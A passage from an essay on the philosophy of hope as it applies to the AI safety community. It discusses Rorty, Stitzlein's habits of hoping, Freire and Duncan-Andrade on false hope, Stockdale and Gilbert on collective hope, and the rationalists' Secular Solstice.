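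Rorty's premises support a weaker conclusion than he wanted. A community doesn't need a guarantee of success to hope and act, but it may still have good reasons to want to know its chances.

### Is a groundless hope just wishful thinking?

If a hope doesn't need grounds, it's hard to tell apart from wishful thinking. Slack accuses Rorty of replacing historical knowledge with "blind faith" in America's promise. The headline of political theorist John Dunn's review, *A postmodernist Mary Poppins* (2000), suggests a similar impatience with Rorty's good cheer.

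Slack's main example is that Rorty praised Václav Havel, the dissident who became president of Czechoslovakia, for his lack of interest in underlying forces and historical trends. Slack thinks people who ignored those forces were unprepared for what capitalism did to the former communist countries. The life expectancy of Russian men fell to 58 in 1994, and by the end of 1999 Russia's economy was little more than half its size ten years earlier. Havel didn't govern Russia, so its collapse is little evidence about his policies, but it does show what can happen when people hope for a better society without asking how the change will work.

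Rorty answered the charge that his convictions lacked foundations. In *The Contingency of Community* (London Review of Books, 1986), he discussed the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that civilised people realise their convictions are only relatively valid and stand up for them anyway. A mother who can't prove that her child's life matters to the universe has no reason to care less about the child. Similarly, Ruth can try to help humanity survive without a philosophical proof that it ought to.

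This answer defends Ruth's desire, but wishful thinking is a fault in belief. People think wishfully when wanting an outcome makes them consider it more likely than the evidence suggests. Someone who badly wants humanity to survive, and puts the chance at 5% because the evidence supports that figure, isn't thinking wishfully. One test is how a person responds to bad news. If Ruth learns that a promising safety method has failed, she should be willing to lower her estimate from 5% to 3%, even though she wants the good outcome as much as before.

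Rorty seems to pass this test, since his forecasts were much darker than his wishes. But his advice is riskier, because people who really stopped worrying about whether their beliefs were well grounded would have no way to notice that their hopes were inflating their estimates. The reply to the charge of wishful thinking therefore works only on the modest reading of his advice, in which people give up guarantees but keep checking the evidence.

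### Hopes that license cruelty

Rorty admits that sincere, morally earnest people have enslaved, tortured and starved millions while reciting the New Testament or the *Communist Manifesto*, and he thinks both texts could still do great harm. He insists this doesn't reduce their value as inspiration, but it is a reason to ask whether the inspiration helped cause the harm.

A defender of Rorty could blame the predictions, since people who are sure history will end in paradise may feel entitled to sacrifice anyone who stands in the way. They would lose that excuse if they kept the hope and dropped the certainty. But certainty can't be the whole explanation, because high stakes can tempt people just as much. Someone who thinks a violent act has a 1% chance of preventing human extinction might try to justify it without claiming to know how history ends.

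Rorty had a better safeguard, though it doesn't come from his account of hope. He adopted the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that liberals are people who think cruelty is the worst thing they do, and he wanted gradual reform within a democracy and a market economy. First Things accuses him of wanting the ends of revolution without the means, but this is a weaker criticism than it sounds, given what revolutionaries have done. A community that hopes to save everybody needs a similar rule about what it won't do, and needs to keep it even when members think breaking it would improve the odds.

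### Forecasts for means, hope for ends

A community that has to choose between strategies needs to predict their effects. Suppose an AI safety group can fund either a technical research project or a campaign for an international treaty. Its members estimate that the research would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point. They think a treaty would raise it by twenty points, and that their campaign would raise the chance of getting a treaty by ten points. The campaign is therefore worth 0.10 × 20, or two points, and they should choose it. If an election then cuts the campaign's effect on the chance of a treaty from ten points to three, the campaign is worth only 0.6 points, and they should choose the research.

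The members want to avoid catastrophe just as much after the election as before it, so they can't use that hope to decide which project to fund. This suggests that people can use forecasts to choose their means and rely on hope to stay committed to their goal. Rorty didn't propose this, but it fits his practice. He never gave odds that fraternity would win, yet he wanted reformers to work out how much of a welfare state the country could afford, which requires forecasts.

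The division of labour also avoids a danger in Pettit's account, on which hopeful people act as if a good outcome had a good chance. If the group acted as if a treaty were likely, it would keep funding the campaign after the research had become the better choice. Instead, members use their real estimates to decide what to fund. Hope matters when the campaign fails and they have to decide whether to look for another approach or disband.

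The line between means and ends isn't always sharp. Most people value avoiding extinction for its own sake, but a group may also have to decide whether to aim for a world where humans keep control of AI or settle for one where they merely survive. Forecasts are relevant to that decision and to whether the group should continue at all. Hope can keep people from quitting just because success is unlikely, but it isn't evidence that carrying on is worth what they give up.

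### A community that keeps score

Many people in the AI safety community care about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. On the modest reading, Rorty's view allows people in the community to keep caring whether their beliefs are well grounded. He would treat a probability, like any other belief, as a tool, and a calibrated probability is useful for choosing between projects.

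Rorty might still ask what P(doom) is useful for. People can check their calibration on questions that resolve often, such as whether a law will pass this year, but nobody can build a track record of predicting the end of the world. Choosing which project to fund also requires an estimate of how much each one would change the odds, which an overall P(doom) doesn't provide. A pragmatist like Rorty would probably tell the community to spend less time arguing about the overall figure and more time making those estimates.

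Shared stories are harder to reconcile with calibration. Rorty didn't judge national stories mainly by their accuracy, because he denied that anyone could be objective about what their country really is. But a story that inspires people can also mislead them about their chances of success. If AI safety workers often tell one another about the few small groups that changed history, and never about the many that failed, newcomers will overestimate how often small groups succeed. The community could also tell stories about the failures, including those of people who were right to try. Its members would then have to stay hopeful while knowing that such efforts usually fail, which is more than Rorty asked of his readers. Rorty says little about how people learn to do this. The philosopher of education Sarah Stitzlein addresses that question by treating hope as a set of habits.

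## Hope as a habit learned with others

Sarah Stitzlein, who teaches education and philosophy at the University of Cincinnati, thinks people learn to hope by practising together. In *Learning How to Hope* (2019), she describes hope as a set of habits that incline people to look for possibilities and to work for changes that would improve their own lives and, often, other people's. She was writing about American democracy, where she saw citizens losing confidence that they could influence policy, so any implications for AI safety are inferences from her account.

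### How a habit of hoping forms

Stitzlein uses Dewey's idea of a habit as a disposition to act in a certain way, which people can acquire, strengthen and change. This is broader than the everyday sense of a habit as something people repeat without thinking, such as biting their nails. Someone with a habit of inquiry who hears that a plan has failed will start asking why, without having to talk themselves into it.

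In *Teaching, Enacting, and Sustaining Hope in the Shadow of COVID-19*, Stitzlein (2022) traces hoping to what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people don't know how to proceed. They investigate it, imagine ways out, and try one. To do this, they need "ends-in-view", Dewey's term for goals that are close and feasible enough to act on. They can change or drop these goals as they learn more. A group that has gone through this process several times is more likely to treat its next crisis as something to investigate.

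Stitzlein therefore prefers to talk about "hoping", an activity. During the pandemic, the superintendent of Stitzlein's local schools urged teachers to look for hope and wrote that she had it in her own heart. Stitzlein objected that hope is something people do, sometimes alone and often together, rather than something they find or contain.

Stitzlein's account of hope as a habit departs from the standard one, which defines hope as a desire plus a belief that the desired outcome is possible. A patient waiting for a biopsy result surely hopes for good news, even though all they can do is wait. Stitzlein could reply that she is only describing political hope. But if hoping simply means acting, hopeful people act by definition, and we can't ask whether hope makes them act more. It's more useful to read her as describing habits that sustain hope. That reading also fits Sam, who could lose hope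 but still have excellent habits of inquiry and keep working out of duty.

### From a playground to a state legislature

In The Conversation's *As Democratic primaries near, educators can teach hope to a polarized citizenry*, Stitzlein describes students in Minneapolis who noticed that one school had a large playground while the school next to it had very little play space. They surveyed students at both schools, gathered evidence of how the inequality affected them, and took their concerns to the administrators and the local press. In the end, they proposed a plan that was fairer to everyone.

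Stitzlein doesn't say what the students wanted at first, but their inquiry could have changed it. A child with nowhere to play might begin by hoping to get the neighbours' playground. After hearing from the neighbours, who would lose out, the child might hope instead for an arrangement that both schools could accept. The second hope is more realistic because fewer people have a reason to block it.

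Stitzlein says the students learned to listen, collaborate and build trust, but ends the story at the proposal, without saying whether they got a playground. A school can reasonably count that learning as a success, since its job is to educate. AI safety workers need a stricter standard, because learning to collaborate would be little comfort if a catastrophe happened anyway.

Stitzlein told Young (2020), in *Can Teaching ‘Hope’ Revive Democracy?*, that she organises her university course, Save Our Schools, around the question "What should we do?" Her students, who include engineers and biologists as well as future teachers, begin by listening to people who work on local education problems. They then study the history of those problems and the research on them. They volunteer with local nonprofits, write letters to newspaper editors, and finally present their proposals to a panel of state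 legislators. Stitzlein says the course has influenced some policies and practices in Ohio's schools.

Her book recommends that schools form communities of inquiry, encourage deliberation and dissent, exercise students' imagination through storytelling, build trust, and teach citizenship as a shared fate. Clubs, churches and community groups can do the same for adults. The list includes dissent because people who can picture a better future often become less willing to put up with the present. After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, students there and elsewhere protested for safer schools. Some teachers helped them prepare press packets, and members of the school's newspaper guest-edited the US edition of *The Guardian*, where they set out the changes they wanted.

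### Why Stitzlein prefers hope to grit

Stitzlein contrasts hoping with two attitudes that she thinks Americans mistake for it. The first is simple optimism, which she had fallen into herself. In an essay for Phi Delta Kappan, a magazine for educators, she recalls walking through snowy New Hampshire on a day of public service in January 2009 with a sign that read "Believe". Within a few months she was back on her couch, content to assume that things would improve. She reports that only about 5% of those who joined Barack Obama's ranks were still active two years later, despite a $30 million effort to revive his campaign organisation.

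The other attitude is grit, which the psychologist Angela Duckworth made popular. It combines passion with perseverance towards a distant goal. Gritty people act, but Stitzlein objects that grit gives them no way to revise their goals through inquiry or conversation, encourages students to endure unfair conditions that they could be changing, and makes each student personally responsible for succeeding or failing.

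Suppose Ruth has spent three years on a method for detecting deception in AI systems, and new results show it fails on the most capable ones. With only grit, she may spend another three years on it, but if she also has the habits Stitzlein describes, she will ask her colleagues what the failure means and perhaps change methods while keeping the goal.

Stitzlein's contrast is a little unfair to grit. People can persevere in a shared cause as well as a private one, and reformers need perseverance to fight an injustice for decades. Her criticism applies best to schools that treat a lack of grit as the reason poor students fall behind. Templeton Ideas (2021) illustrates this with students who can't finish online assignments because they have no internet access at home. An optimistic teacher waits for the situation to improve, and a teacher who believes in grit expects the students to find a way.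 A teacher who hopes as Stitzlein recommends changes the format of the homework. On this account, people need hope to work out what to aim for and grit to continue through setbacks.

### When teachers lose heart

Teachers who have lost the habit of hope can't easily pass it on. Nolan and Stitzlein (2011) wrote *Meaningful Hope for Teachers in Times of High Anxiety and Low Morale* for teachers who were struggling to sustain their own hope and their students'. They identified fatalism, passivity and a lack of persistent motivation as obstacles. They advised teachers to form supportive communities of inquiry, cultivate habits of hope in their students, and practise "confirmation", which in the philosophy of education usually means recognising and encouraging the best in another person. They counted gratitude as part of hope, along with reflection, action and imagination.

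Kathy Hytten, another philosopher of education, agreed with most of this but thought it incomplete. In *Building and Sustaining Hope* (2011), she argued that hope also requires habits of community building and of social and political activism, because people can sustain it only if they work to change unjust systems as well as themselves. If a testing policy is making teachers miserable, supportive colleagues can help them bear it, but the policy will keep making them miserable until somebody changes it.

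The same reasoning applies to AI safety. A researcher who is anxious because companies are racing to build more powerful systems may feel better after talking to sympathetic colleagues, but the race continues. A community that looks after its members' morale and does nothing about the source of their anxiety is practising only part of what Hytten recommends, though her addition doesn't mean that every researcher must become a campaigner.

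### What the pandemic changed

Stitzlein published her book at nearly the same time as COVID-19 appeared. In 2022 she wrote that the pandemic had exposed faults in the book. She had concentrated on political despair and set aside more personal kinds, such as those behind rising rates of suicide and opioid addiction. She now thought political and personal despair were inseparable. People in despair tend to feel disconnected from others, and the pandemic closed the schools, parks and civic organisations where they might have met to solve problems together.

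Stitzlein also put more weight on how much harder it is for some people to hope than for others. About 175,000 American children had lost a parent or main caregiver. Other people had lost jobs, or spent their spare hours looking after children who couldn't go to school. Hoping in her sense takes time and energy, and she accepted that it may be a luxury for some people and that urging them to be hopeful may be unfair or even harmful. She had already told Young that her own background might limit her understanding of the despair that comes from long-standing racism. She noted that some scholars of colour recommend withdrawing from the kind of politics she favours and building protective communities instead.

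The philosopher Winston Thompson warned that leaders can use hope to distract people from present injustices. Stitzlein's remedy is "bifocal vision", looking back and forth between the future people want and the conditions they live in now. Employees would have a reason to practise this at an AI company that talked constantly about the diseases its future systems will cure and seldom about the risks of its current ones.

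The pandemic also showed how hard it can be to agree on what to hope for. Stitzlein asks whether people should have hoped to eradicate the virus or to reduce the suffering of the sick. People who hope to avoid doom have a similar problem because they disagree about which outcomes count as doom. The education theorist Gert Biesta, whom Stitzlein quotes, thinks that when teachers help students examine their hopes, compatibility with other people's hopes matters more than realism. This is good advice for a classroom of students with rival ambitions, but a safety team also has to know whether its plan could work.

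Joldersma (2021), in *Echoes of the Coming Kingdom of God on Earth in America*, made a different criticism, that the "we" in Stitzlein's book always means Americans. He compared her hope to postmillennialism, a Protestant doctrine that Christians prepare the world for Christ's return by gradually improving it. Many early Americans expected this to happen in their own country. The comparison doesn't refute Stitzlein, since a hope can resemble a religious one and still be reasonable. But in 2022 Stitzlein conceded that the stories people tell about a better future should extend beyond the US. That makes her view easier to apply to AI than Rorty's, which depended heavily on national pride.

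### Freire, Duncan-Andrade and false hope

Hope had a place in radical education long before Stitzlein's book. Paulo Freire (1921–1997), a Brazilian educator known for teaching poor adults to read, went into exile after the military coup of 1964. In *Pedagogy of Hope*, he warned that people who expect hope alone to transform the world are on their way to hopelessness and fatalism. He was equally critical of anyone who tries to improve the world without hope, as if the struggle consisted of "calculated acts alone". In his view, hope is a need that comes with being human, and it requires "an anchoring in practice".

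Freire and Stitzlein agree that hope without action is useless, but disagree about where hope comes from. Stitzlein thinks people learn it, while Freire thinks they need it whether or not they are taught it. If Freire is right, a teacher's task is more to give students something worthwhile to do with their hope than to create it.

Freire's remark about calculated acts challenges people who choose projects by estimating how much each would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would probably tell them that their calculations won't keep them going. This is too strong as a claim about every individual, because Sam can make the calculations and carry on from duty. It's more plausible about a movement, which has to attract newcomers and keep people who don't have Sam's stamina.

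In *Note to Educators*, Duncan-Andrade (2009) built on Freire's warning. He thought urban American schools often offered young people false hope, and he described three forms of it. Hokey hope is the promise that anyone who works hard and follows the rules will succeed. Mythical hope is the belief that a few exceptional successes, such as Obama's election, prove that everyone now has a fair chance. Hope deferred is the expectation that young people will wait for a better society while their teachers blame the system and do little to help them now. *Cultivating Critical Hope*, a chapter on student leadership, traces hokey hope to a wish to stay optimistic, which leads people to leave known injustices unaddressed.

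Duncan-Andrade contrasts these with critical hope, which has three parts. YouthREX's *Enacting Hope in Working With Young People* (2020), a factsheet for youth workers, summarises them. Educators offer material hope when they give young people the resources to deal with the forces affecting their lives. They practise Socratic hope when they and their students examine injustice together and look for ways to make society fairer. Audacious hope is solidarity with the students and the wider community.

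Stitzlein's communities of inquiry resemble Socratic hope, and hokey hope resembles grit as she describes it. Duncan-Andrade's main addition is the material part, which means that hungry students need to be fed as well as taught to investigate the causes of hunger. He also asks more of teachers than Stitzlein did in her early work, because they have to share their students' troubles as well as guide their inquiry.

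His categories were meant for young people who suffer from poverty and racism, and most AI safety researchers are much better off. Still, some false hopes in AI safety would fit them. A training programme would offer hokey hope if it told every applicant that hard work leads to a job in the field, when there are few jobs. People would be deferring hope if they did no alignment research because they expected future AI systems to do it for them. Those working out how to make automated research trustworthy are not deferring hope, since they are trying to bring about the conditions for it.

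### What happens in an AI safety fellowship

Some people enter AI safety through fellowships, where small groups meet regularly to discuss readings. Many focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One person who had facilitated an AGI safety fellowship for a few weeks described feeling inspired each time they walked into the room. The group included experienced engineers and scientists as well as newcomers. The facilitator was encouraged by small things, such as a participant anticipating an argument in the readings, and by larger ones, such as someone redirecting their career towards AI safety.

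The facilitator knew the difficulties, including short timelines and gaps in researchers' basic understanding, and wondered whether all the work might come to nothing. But the meetings left the facilitator feeling that the problem could be solved, and that people would find a solution if one was possible. The second belief is mistaken as a forecast, because people can fail to find a possible solution before time or resources run out. The facilitator used it instead for steadiness in moments of despair, which is closer to Pettit's idea of acting as if the chances were good.

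Members of a fellowship like this practise some of the habits Stitzlein recommends. They inquire into a shared problem, discuss it, and have a chance to build trust. The facilitator imagined Earth as a lifeboat that people were trying to steer away from rocks, an image of shared fate. Participants who take up a research topic are beginning to test ideas, though a few weeks is too short to show whether they can revise a hope that fails.

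Dissent is harder to judge. Participants might question every argument in a reading and never ask whether the course has chosen the right problem. Criticism can also go too far. *Teaching Dispositions*, which concerns graduate students preparing to work in community literacy, cites Paul Feigenbaum's warning that people who hold themselves to a perfect standard may avoid trying to change anything. A fellowship could have the same effect if it trained people to find the flaw in every alignment proposal but never asked them to improve one.

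The largest difference from Save Our Schools is whom the students meet. Stitzlein sends her students to listen to teachers and nonprofit workers before they propose anything, and state legislators discuss next steps with them at the end of the course. A group of engineers and scientists may develop solidarity without meeting many of the people AI will affect, or anyone with the power to regulate it. A fellowship could fix this fairly cheaply by having participants interview such people and bring them a proposal.

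One facilitator's testimony shows that a fellowship can give somebody hope, but not that the participants gained any, and people who were already in despair may not have applied. The facilitator also wrote it before the course ended. An essay from the University of Notre Dame cites many studies in which more hopeful people, including college students, report less anxiety and more productivity. But people whose work is going well have more reason to be hopeful, so these correlations don't show that teaching hope would improve anyone's work.

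Better evidence would come from asking participants about their hopes before the course, at the end, and a year later, and comparing them with similar applicants who didn't get a place. *Democratizing School Reform* (2026), a study of middle schools where students helped decide how to spend money, suggests what such a comparison might show. Compared with other students, these students gained knowledge, and for a short time they became more confident that they could make a difference. This confidence weakened in places that were less responsive to them. Fellows might likewise leave a course full of hope and lose it if companies and governments ignore what they propose, as one would expect from Hytten's argument.

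### A short deadline and perhaps one chance

Democratic education suits a society that can try again, where a school that teaches citizenship badly one year can improve the next. Educators have been experimenting with Dewey's ideas for about a century. Many AI safety workers expect to have far less time, and some think there could be no second chance after the first failure to control a very powerful system. They might reasonably doubt that they have time for a slow education in hoping.

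Students are short of time as well. A school system can correct its mistakes over decades, but each child goes through it only once, so a reform that arrives when a student is thirty is too late for that student. This is why Duncan-Andrade counts hope deferred as false hope. However, when a school fails one group of children, other people can learn from the failure, whereas human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

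Whether a full-time course in these habits is worth the time depends on how long a researcher expects to have. Suppose a researcher thinks that safety work can make a difference for the next five years. A three-month course would take up 5% of that time. If it kept the researcher from burning out after three years, they would work for 4.75 years instead of 3. If the researcher expected to have only six months, the same course would take up half of that time, and it would make more sense to learn the habits on the job, for example by having a team meet after every failed experiment to decide what to try next.

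The pandemic suggests that people should learn to solve problems together before an emergency. Millions of lives depended on quick decisions, yet Stitzlein says Americans floundered over lockdowns, masks and vaccines. She also told Young that finding common ground between people with different political views takes a lot of time and careful conversation, so an AI safety community that expects an emergency has a reason to start early.

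Having only one chance is a more serious difficulty than having little time. People can prepare for events they may face only once, as pilots do when they practise engine failures in a simulator. AI safety teams can similarly practise on weaker systems and learn from what goes wrong. But a simulator is useful because it behaves like the aircraft, and researchers disagree about how much their experience with today's AI systems will help them control far more capable ones. If most of it carries over, they will have had many attempts before the one that matters most, but if little does, they could develop excellent habits and still be unprepared.

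Stitzlein's case for meliorism has the same limitation. She bases it on historical evidence that people can improve things by working together, and Joldersma quotes her as seeing an "overall trend of progress" in America. All of this evidence comes from societies that survived their mistakes, so it gives good reason to hope that people can reform a school or a law but much less reason to hope that they can solve a problem on the first try.

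The habits Stitzlein describes could affect how well people use the time before the decisive attempt, though no habit can provide a second chance where there isn't one. For example, Ruth's team might notice sooner that its method was failing, and her colleagues might trust one another enough to say so.

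## What makes a hope collective

People can learn to hope from one another and still hope separately, just as people who learned French in the same class can read it alone. Stitzlein explains how communities teach hope, but not what makes a hope belong to the community itself.

In *Hope, Solidarity, and Justice*, the philosopher Katie Stockdale (2021) compares two hopes to explain what makes a hope collective. Nearly everyone hopes to be happy, but this is only a parallel hope. It would be odd to call it collective, since no group has formed to pursue it. Members of the Me Too movement against sexual violence have a common hope for gender justice, and it seems to belong to the movement.

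The comparison isn't quite fair, because people hoping for their own happiness are hoping for different outcomes. Stockdale gives a clearer example in a footnote. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, almost everyone hoped that scientists would find a vaccine. They all wanted the same thing, and Stockdale thinks this hope helped some of them through a very hard time, but she still doesn't count it as collective.

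### Stockdale's three conditions

Like other critics of the standard account, Stockdale adds a third element to desire and belief in possibility. She thinks hopeful people see the possibility of the outcome in a favourable light, and that this is an emotional experience similar to perception. They mostly don't choose to see it that way, any more than they choose to see a red object as red. In her view, a hope becomes collective when it meets three conditions:

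1. **Sharing:** at least some others share the hope.
2. **Joint activity:** activity in a collective action setting causes or strengthens people's favourable view of the possibility, and the hopeful feelings that go with it.
3. **Mutual expression:** members express their hope to one another, and this produces an emotional atmosphere of hope that extends across the group.

The joint activity condition makes the hope depend on the group. Stockdale imagines a woman with very little hope for women's rights who joins a protest out of anger and a sense of justice. As she marches with the others, she begins to think gender justice might really come about. Stockdale also quotes Rita Wong, a Canadian writer who joined a Healing Walk through Alberta's tar sands. Wong thought that on her own she would have "shrunk down into despair". On the walk she still felt sick at the destruction, but also quietly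 hopeful.

Stockdale explains mutual expression by drawing on research into how emotions converge in crowds. Suppose an activist gives a speech to a room full of supporters. The activist's words and tone make the listeners more hopeful, and so does seeing others listen intently. The listeners nod, smile and cheer, which makes the people around them more hopeful still. Eventually each person's sense that "I am hoping" becomes a sense that "we are hoping together".

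Members of a group don't all have to feel the same thing to share a collective hope. Stockdale expects that Indigenous women and white women at a rally would respond differently to an Indigenous woman's call to action, though both might share in the hope. She admits that this difference makes the hope collective in a weaker sense. But she suspects that anyone who required identical feelings would end up denying that collective emotions exist.

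### Hoping with a group but not alone

Stockdale also claims that a member may share in a group's hope without having that hope individually. One of her examples is a male ally who, on his own, isn't hopeful about achieving gender justice. When he commits to the movement's goal and acts with others, he may come to share their hope.

This need not be a contradiction if a person's hope can depend on the setting. Sam, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% and despairs, might spend an evening with colleagues who are excited about a new result and see the remaining 5% as a real possibility. On the way home, it might seem negligible again. Sam's credence could stay at 95% throughout, with only the way Sam sees the remaining 5% changing.

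For Stockdale, a group has a collective hope only if people in it feel that hope. If Sam sits through the evening unmoved, the colleagues may have a collective hope, but Sam doesn't share in it. Some other group attitudes don't depend on what the members feel. Cobb and Green (2017), in *The Theological Virtue of Hope as a Social Virtue*, note that the members of a group needn't share its attitudes, and give the example of a jury. Jurors can find a defendant not guilty because the evidence is too weak, even if they privately suspect that the defendant did it.

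### Committing to a goal and committing to hope

Stockdale thinks a movement's hope grows out of its members' joint commitment to a goal. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert uses this term for a commitment that people make together and that doesn't reduce to their personal commitments. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015) starts with the commitment one person makes by deciding to do something. If Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and absent-mindedly walks the other way, she has made a mistake. But she can end this commitment whenever she likes by changing her mind.

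Two people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness for it and knows that the other has done so. For example, Bob says "Shall we dance?" and Lily says "Yes! Let's". Normally, neither can then cancel the commitment alone, and each gains the standing to make demands of the other. If Anna and Marco have committed to waiting together for Roberta and Marco starts to leave, Anna can tell him to stay and rebuke him if he goes. Gilbert says that people with a joint commitment must act "as a body", which roughly means that together they must imitate a single person. She doesn't think this creates a group consciousness.

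Someone can take part in a joint commitment without having a matching personal one. Stockdale says she might be jointly committed to gender justice as part of Me Too even if she would never pursue it alone, perhaps because she thought it would be futile. Sam could likewise join Ruth, Ines and Tomas in agreeing to build a monitor for AI systems. If Sam then quit without telling the others, they could complain, however likely any of them thought the project was to succeed.

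Gilbert analyses collective emotions in the same way. In *How we feel*, a critical article about her view, León and Zahavi explain that Gilbert thinks a group shares excitement exactly when its members have made a joint commitment "to be excited as a body". Suppose Alice, Ben and Chris have made this commitment about Stella's prize. If Alice angrily asks why Stella had to win another one, Ben and Chris can rebuke her. None of them has to feel excited, because they are committed only to a public performance.

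By the same reasoning, the members of a safety team would hope collectively if they had jointly committed to hope as a body. Stockdale rejects this view because she thinks it requires people to endorse their emotion too strongly. People who commit to a goal and act on it together may find themselves "swept up" in the hope that they will succeed, without ever having committed to feeling it.

León and Zahavi argue, using evidence from infants, that people can share emotions without any joint commitment. Babies of two or three months exchange smiles with their caregivers and become distressed if the adult's face suddenly goes blank. These exchanges look like shared emotion, but babies don't seem capable of making commitments. León and Zahavi accept that Gilbert's account fits some cases, such as a group that agrees to treat anyone who reveals its secrets with anger and contempt, but they don't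 think these cases are typical.

Sam's colleagues would be annoyed if Sam told a journalist that their project was hopeless. Gilbert's view might explain this, but the colleagues' commitment to the project explains it equally well, since Sam would be making the project harder to carry out. Stockdale's view is also a better fit for people who value honest forecasts, because a duty to appear hopeful would add to the pressure to conform that close communities already produce.

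### Hoping alongside others and hoping with them

The political theorist Antonin Lacelle-Webster (2024) makes a distinction similar to Stockdale's in *The Political Work and Experience of Hoping with Others*. He finds two kinds of hope in a speech by Harvey Milk, the first openly gay man elected to political office in California. Milk described how, after the killing of a gay man in San Francisco, people lit candles on Castro Street and looked for something to give them hope. They were standing together, but Lacelle-Webster thinks each could in theory have found hope alone, and he calls this hoping alongside others.

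Milk also told the gay community that it had to give hope to young gay people, including the hope of "a better place to come to" if the pressures at home were too great. They could have that hope only because an organised community existed. Lacelle-Webster calls this hoping with others. He describes three conditions for it, originally based on Hannah Arendt's ideas of natality, action and promises. He admits that Arendt is a surprising source, because she thought hope could tempt people to abandon the real world for an imaginary one.

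Natality is Arendt's term for the human capacity to begin something new. Lacelle-Webster takes from it that people need public spaces where they can see one another and where different points of view can open up new possibilities. He takes from her idea of action that working with others is uncertain. Nobody knows what other people will do, and nobody can bring about the outcome alone, so people have to coordinate and develop a shared picture of the future instead of just adding up their separate hopes. They also need to promise one another to act together in particular ways. These promises make the future a little more predictable, though he thinks people can and should renegotiate them as the group changes.

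Stockdale concentrates on how a hope feels and spreads, while Lacelle-Webster is more interested in how people organise. A committee that argued about its priorities and divided up the work could meet all of Lacelle-Webster's conditions even if its members showed no enthusiasm, but it would have more trouble meeting Stockdale's mutual expression condition.

### How hope creates commitments

In Stockdale's account, people commit to a goal and hope follows. Fife (2024) argues in *The Generative Power of Collective Hope* that collective hope also creates new political commitments, besides sustaining existing ones. Fife's example is the prison abolition movement, whose members are motivated partly by imagining together what a different society would be like. A newcomer might come to a meeting out of curiosity, help the others work out what a town could do instead of jailing people, and leave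 having agreed to organise the next meeting.

If this happens often, collective hope can help a movement grow as well as survive. An AI safety group could test the idea by recording how many people take on new work after its hopeful meetings and how many after its ordinary ones.

Fife also thinks collective hope can emerge only if some members "hold hope" for the rest. They do this by staying hopeful themselves and supporting other people's capacity to hope. Ruth holds hope for Sam if she stays hopeful through a bad month and helps Sam see what the two of them could still try.

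A group made up only of people like Sam would therefore have nobody to hold hope. Stockdale's account may be more encouraging, because her protester gains hope by marching with others. Perhaps people who had all lost hope could be encouraged by seeing the others turn up anyway. But someone would have to become hopeful first, and neither account guarantees that anyone will.

A movement can also value hope too much. Inquest's *In Defense of Hopelessness*, which is also about prison abolition, warns that this may alienate people who don't hope easily, and says that the movement has room for them. Fife's view is compatible with this, since only some members need to hold hope and the others can still do useful work.

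### Strangers, crowds and group chats

The table applies Stockdale's conditions to four cases. She discusses the vaccine and rally cases herself, and the verdicts on the other two are inferences from her account.

| Case | Do others share the hope? | Does joint activity cause or strengthen it? | Does mutual expression spread it through the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers hoping for a vaccine | Yes | No | No |
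| A rally | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the crowd responds |
| A research network that meets mostly online | Usually | Yes, if members work together | Only if members respond to one another |
| The 2025 Secular Solstice | Probably, for many | For some | For some |

Scientists developing a vaccine can have a collective hope for it if their work together makes them more hopeful and they encourage one another. The public hopes for the same vaccine in parallel. Two strangers waiting for it might cheer each other up at a bus stop, but they aren't part of a group trying to produce it. Stockdale says something similar about a team of doctors, nurses and social workers who all hope that their patient will get better.

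A rally is the easiest case of collective hope, though the people there may have come with different hopes. Stockdale imagines a protest against a pipeline. Some people attend out of duty, with no hope of stopping it, and others hope to stop this pipeline but don't expect environmental justice ever to be achieved. As they listen to the speeches and see others react hopefully, they may all come to share a hope for environmental justice. If the speaker is dull and everyone stares at their phones, the rally doesn't meet the mutual expression condition.

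An online research network is harder to judge. Suppose thirty alignment researchers in several countries share results in a chat channel and have a video call once a month. They can easily make a joint commitment, because each can declare their readiness where all the others will read it. They can also meet the joint activity condition without being in the same place. Wong drew hope on the Healing Walk partly from thinking of people who couldn't make the journey but had asked the walkers to carry their wishes. Similarly, a researcher in Toronto could become more hopeful because a colleague in Nairobi got an experiment to work.

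Mutual expression is the hardest condition for an online group to meet. In Stockdale's examples, people express hope through their faces, voices and cheering, and a thumbs-up in a chat channel is a poor substitute. Video calls help, and so do messages in which people explain why a result encouraged them. If members only post code and deadlines, they may have a joint commitment but hope only as individuals. People who read the channel but never post may not even share the commitment, because they haven't expressed readiness to join it.

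### The Secular Solstice

The Secular Solstice is a winter gathering of the rationalist community, which formed online around the goal of reasoning better and has many members who work on AI safety. Raymond Arnold, a web developer, started it in 2011 with 19 friends in a New York apartment. According to the Secular Solstice website, the group put out their lamps until only one candle was left, then put that out and sat in the dark before relighting everything.

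Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes the gathering of nearly 500 people in Berkeley on 6 December 2025. The audience sang along with a live band and a choir of 28. The lights dimmed with each sombre song or speech until Arnold, sitting on the edge of the stage, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." Then the lights gradually came up, and people switched on the fairy lights they were wearing. The last song was about humans leaving Earth thousands of years from now.

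In *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025), Arnold says he expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to share his pessimism, and he wasn't trying to convert anyone to it. He wanted to help people grieve in advance, so that their fear would have less power over them, and then to end with as much hope as he could muster. Before the event, he wrote in *Future Proofing Solstice* that many attendees don't care about the AI question at all. So although many people there probably hoped humanity would survive AI, not everyone had come because of that hope.

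The singing strengthened some people's hope. In *Little Echo*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agrees with Arnold that humanity is not the favourite. Yet midway through the event he found himself thinking, "I believe that we will win." He was remembering an advertisement for the US men's soccer team at the 2014 World Cup, which he notes they didn't win. His experience is a good example of the hopeful feeling Stockdale describes, which arises in a group without a change in the person's forecast.

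Another attendee had the opposite experience. They had left the 2024 Solstice feeling defiant and ready to act, but found the 2025 event painful and its uplifting end weak. They went home "angry and sad", and described the evening as "Depression as a service". The Religion News Service reporter heard increasing defiance in the later songs, "if not quite hope". Defiance is different from hope, since Sam could sing defiantly without any hope of success.

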